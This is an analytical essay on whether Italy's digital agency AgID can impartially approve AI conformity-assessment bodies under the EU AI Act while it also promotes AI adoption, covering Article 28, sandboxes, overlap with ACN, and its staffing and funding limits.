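The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission had five commissioners with fixed terms, so it was more independent of the White House than AgID is of the Italian government. But it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics thought its promotion weakened its licensing. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new regulator. The comparison is loose, because AgID approves the firms that check AI systems and does not license the systems themselves.

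### What Article 28 forbids

Article 28 of the AI Act contains the main rules on how a notifying authority must organise itself.

| Rule | What AgID may not do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest with conformity assessment bodies; objective and impartial work | Hold a stake in a testing firm that it approves | Promoting AI in general |
| Different people assess an applicant and decide on it | Let assessors rule on their own findings | Having both groups answer to the same director general |
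| No conformity assessments and no consultancy on a commercial or competitive basis | Certify AI systems or sell advice | Free guidance for developers, public offices and applicants |
| Enough competent staff | Work without the necessary expertise in fields such as IT, AI and law | How many people are enough |

The ban on conflicts of interest covers only conflicts with conformity assessment bodies, so AgID does not have such a conflict merely because it wants hospitals and town halls to use AI. The duty to be objective and impartial is broader, and a critic could argue that an agency with targets for AI adoption cannot meet it.

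It is hard to oppose AgID's designation as a whole on the ground that the agency also promotes AI, because the AI Act itself gives national authorities work that helps AI developers. Article 57 requires them to set up regulatory sandboxes, partly to encourage innovation, and Article 70 lets them advise small companies on the rules. EU lawmakers therefore accepted some mixing of roles. They did not say how much, and a state could leave most of this work to an authority that does not approve testing firms.

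### How AgID promotes AI

AgID's promotional work goes well beyond giving speeches about AI:

- **National strategy.** Under Article 19 of Law 132/2025, the Presidency of the Council of Ministers prepares the national AI strategy in agreement with AgID and ACN. It also uses AgID to monitor how the strategy is carried out.
- **Guidelines.** In February 2025 AgID opened a public consultation on draft guidelines for adopting AI in public administration.
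- **Targets.** The targets of 150 AI projects for 2025 and 400 for 2026 come from the three-year plan for IT in public administration. A project that later fails would still count.
- **Research and training.** Article 7 of the June 2026 draft decree, by the Governo italiano, lets AgID sign agreements with universities, public research bodies and technical institutes for projects that promote AI.
- **Sandbox.** AgID and ACN will run the national test environment for developers together.

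Most of this work has little to do with the firms that test AI systems. A chatbot launched by a town hall counts toward AgID's targets but will almost never need a certificate from a notified body. The targets would matter to AgID's decisions on firms applying to become notified bodies mainly when a project used biometrics or a regulated product.

The research agreements could create a more direct conflict. Suppose AgID and a university run a joint project on AI in hospitals, and the university's testing laboratory then applies to become a notified body. AgID would be judging its own partner, which is much closer to what Article 28 forbids. The draft's Article 7 includes no procedure for that case. The simplest solution would be to exclude everyone who worked on the project from handling the application and have Accredia assess the laboratory.

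AgID already works with the National Research Council on website testing. According to the government's technical report on the draft decree, *Relazione tecnica*, the council may also carry out risk analysis and independent technical checks for the sandbox. If one of the council's laboratories applied for approval, AgID would depend on the council for some tasks while supervising it for others.

The sandbox raises a different difficulty. At the end of a trial, the developer can ask for a report on what it did and learned. Article 57 requires notified bodies to take such reports "positively into account" to speed up their assessments. A notified body might therefore have to decide whether to trust a favourable report that AgID helped to write, knowing that AgID can suspend the body's own approval. It could still refuse the certificate, but it may feel pressure not to.

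### A weak applicant during a shortage

Suppose that in spring 2028 a public hospital wants cameras that recognise patients with dementia when they wander off their ward, and data protection law allows this. European standards for such systems are still incomplete, so the developer needs a certificate from a notified body. Italy has none for biometrics, and the German ones have a one-year waiting list. The hospital's project is among the launches AgID has promised for 2028.

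The testing firm in Turin now applies. It has good lawyers and auditors, but only one engineer who can test facial-recognition systems, and no accreditation certificate. If AgID approves the firm, the hospital may get its cameras that year.

AgID should refuse, at least for now, because Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough competent staff of its own. Several safeguards would make it harder to approve the firm anyway:

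1. The AgID officials who assess the firm cannot make the final decision, so someone else has to read their findings and take responsibility for ignoring them.
2. Because the firm has no accreditation certificate, the Commission and the other member states see its documents and have two months to object.
3. If the firm gets through, AgID's later audits could still expose the problem.
4. The Commission could also investigate.

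The first safeguard protects against an assessor who is careless or too friendly with the firm, but it does much less if the assessor and the decision-maker both work for a director general who needs the hospital project to go ahead. The audits have a similar weakness, because AgID would have to admit that its own approval was a mistake. Scrutiny from outside Italy is the most useful safeguard in this case, since neither Germany nor the Commission has a stake in AgID's targets, though how well it works depends on whether anyone abroad reads the file closely.

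The courts would probably correct AgID's mistakes only when it wrongly rejects a firm, because that firm has good reason to appeal. If AgID wrongly approves a firm, neither the firm nor the hospital will complain, and the patients whom the cameras fail to recognise may never learn who certified the cameras.

AgID could also respond to the shortage without lowering its standards. It could tell the firm exactly what it lacks, as long as AgID did not sell this advice as a consultant. If the firm were competent to check simpler biometric systems, AgID could approve it for those alone. It could encourage established testing companies to apply. These steps would all promote AI and be compatible with Article 28.

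Neither Article 28 nor the draft's Article 13 requires AgID to keep its adoption targets away from the people who handle applications. AgID could do this in its own procedures by giving the approval unit its own head, excluding adoption figures from that person's performance goals and publishing the reasons for each approval.

### Why the two jobs might help each other

The best argument for giving AgID both jobs is that it needs to understand AI to judge the people who test it. An official who has helped public offices buy AI systems has seen what developers leave out of their documentation and which tests they avoid. That official may notice that a testing firm has only one suitable engineer, which a lawyer checking its application against Article 31 might miss if the staff list looks impressive. AgID would also learn early from developers if testing firms were becoming scarce.

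The government makes a version of this argument. Its *Relazione tecnica* describes the new tasks as consistent with AgID's existing work and says the agency has the necessary skills "at least in part", but does not specify which skills are missing.

AgID also has a long-term interest in being strict, because public offices might avoid AI for years if a certified system caused a scandal. But the target is due in December and the scandal may come under a different director general, so this interest is a weak protection in the hospital case.

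AgID's approval staff have reason to consult its promotion staff, who are in contact with the market, but the same people need not do both jobs, and the same manager need not set their goals. AgID could keep most of the benefit of that contact by letting its AI specialists advise on applications but not decide them.

### Overlap between AgID and ACN

Fernanda Faini, a researcher in legal informatics at the online university Pegaso, warned two committees of the Chamber of Deputies on 6 May 2025 that the tasks of AgID and ACN overlap. In her written testimony, *Osservazioni e proposte* (Faini 2025), she called the division of work between them unconvincing. The law limits ACN's promotion of AI to cybersecurity, but she argued that security is mostly part of developing an AI system, so it is hard to tell where AgID's promotional work ends and ACN's begins. She expected the same problem in the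 sandbox.

Faini also doubted that Italy should add such a large subject to two agencies that already had broad and complex duties. She proposed a new, separate authority with control over its own organisation and finances, partly to make decisions more impartial. A memo for the same hearing, *Nota in merito al disegno di legge* (2025), described the choice of AgID and ACN as strategic but called for clear rules to prevent disputes over who is responsible for what.

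Her criticism is convincing on promotion and the sandbox, but weaker on approving testing firms, where ACN has no competing power. The two jobs overlap when a certified system goes wrong.

Article 7 of the draft decree partly addresses this by requiring AgID and the market surveillance authorities to sign agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents. The coordination committee can give them common guidance on those agreements. The draft refers disputes between ACN and the authorities for particular products to an existing legal procedure, but for disputes between AgID and ACN it relies on the agreements and the committee. This may be enough if the agencies cooperate, but it would do little to settle a dispute if they don't.

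In July 2026 Valentino, president of the competition authority AGCM, asked for a seat on the committee when it discusses matters that affect his authority's work (*Memoria del Presidente dell'Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato*). The draft already gave the financial authorities a seat on those terms. Neither arrangement would deal with AgID's double role, because the committee coordinates the authorities and is not tasked with separating the roles within any one of them.

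### Staff and money

Article 70 requires the authorities to have adequate resources, but Law 132/2025 requires them to use only the staff and money they already have. AgID can meet both requirements only if it has spare capacity or can move staff from other work.

The government's own account casts doubt on whether AgID can do both. The *Relazione tecnica* states that AgID can absorb the new tasks gradually, without an immediate change to its structure. But the same passage acknowledges that AgID's staff and money remain limited, and that the need to increase both has been raised several times before. That complaint probably came from AgID, although the report is the government's. The report gives no staff number or budget for the notifying role.

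ACN's funding and specialist staff have grown steadily since its creation in 2021. A decree of September 2025 allows it to employ up to 669 people in 2026. Most of the agency does not work on AI, but the figure suggests that ACN can find a few more specialists more easily than AgID can.

The draft gives AgID two possible sources of extra money, and neither is well suited to building a team:

- **Charges for audits.** This income from notified bodies starts only after AgID has approved one. The clause on charges does not mention the assessment of new applicants, which is the work AgID will have to do first.
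- **Fines.** The government justifies giving AgID the money from its fines by citing the agency's "persistent" staff shortages, which sits badly with its claim that existing resources are enough. It also declines to estimate how much the fines will bring in.

AgID cannot rely on fines to fund permanent jobs, because the fines may never come. Funding from fines also gives the agency a financial reason to punish the firms it supervises. That incentive would work against its wish to have more of these firms, but having both bad incentives would not make the agency impartial.

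AgID may not need many people, because only a small share of AI systems require a notified body and probably only a few Italian bodies will apply for notification each year. But the team needs to understand machine learning, testing methods, product rules and fundamental rights. Using Accredia for the assessments would ease the shortage of people with this expertise, but AgID would still need staff who could tell when Accredia had missed something.

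Faini also pointed out that public offices still had not put parts of the Digital Administration Code into practice because they lacked resources, and she feared that the AI law, too, would be carried out only on paper. For AgID, this could mean having a complete set of procedures but nobody able to question an applicant's technical claims.

Article 70 also requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have adequate money and staff. The next report is due by 2 August 2027, around the time AgID could receive its first cluster of applications.
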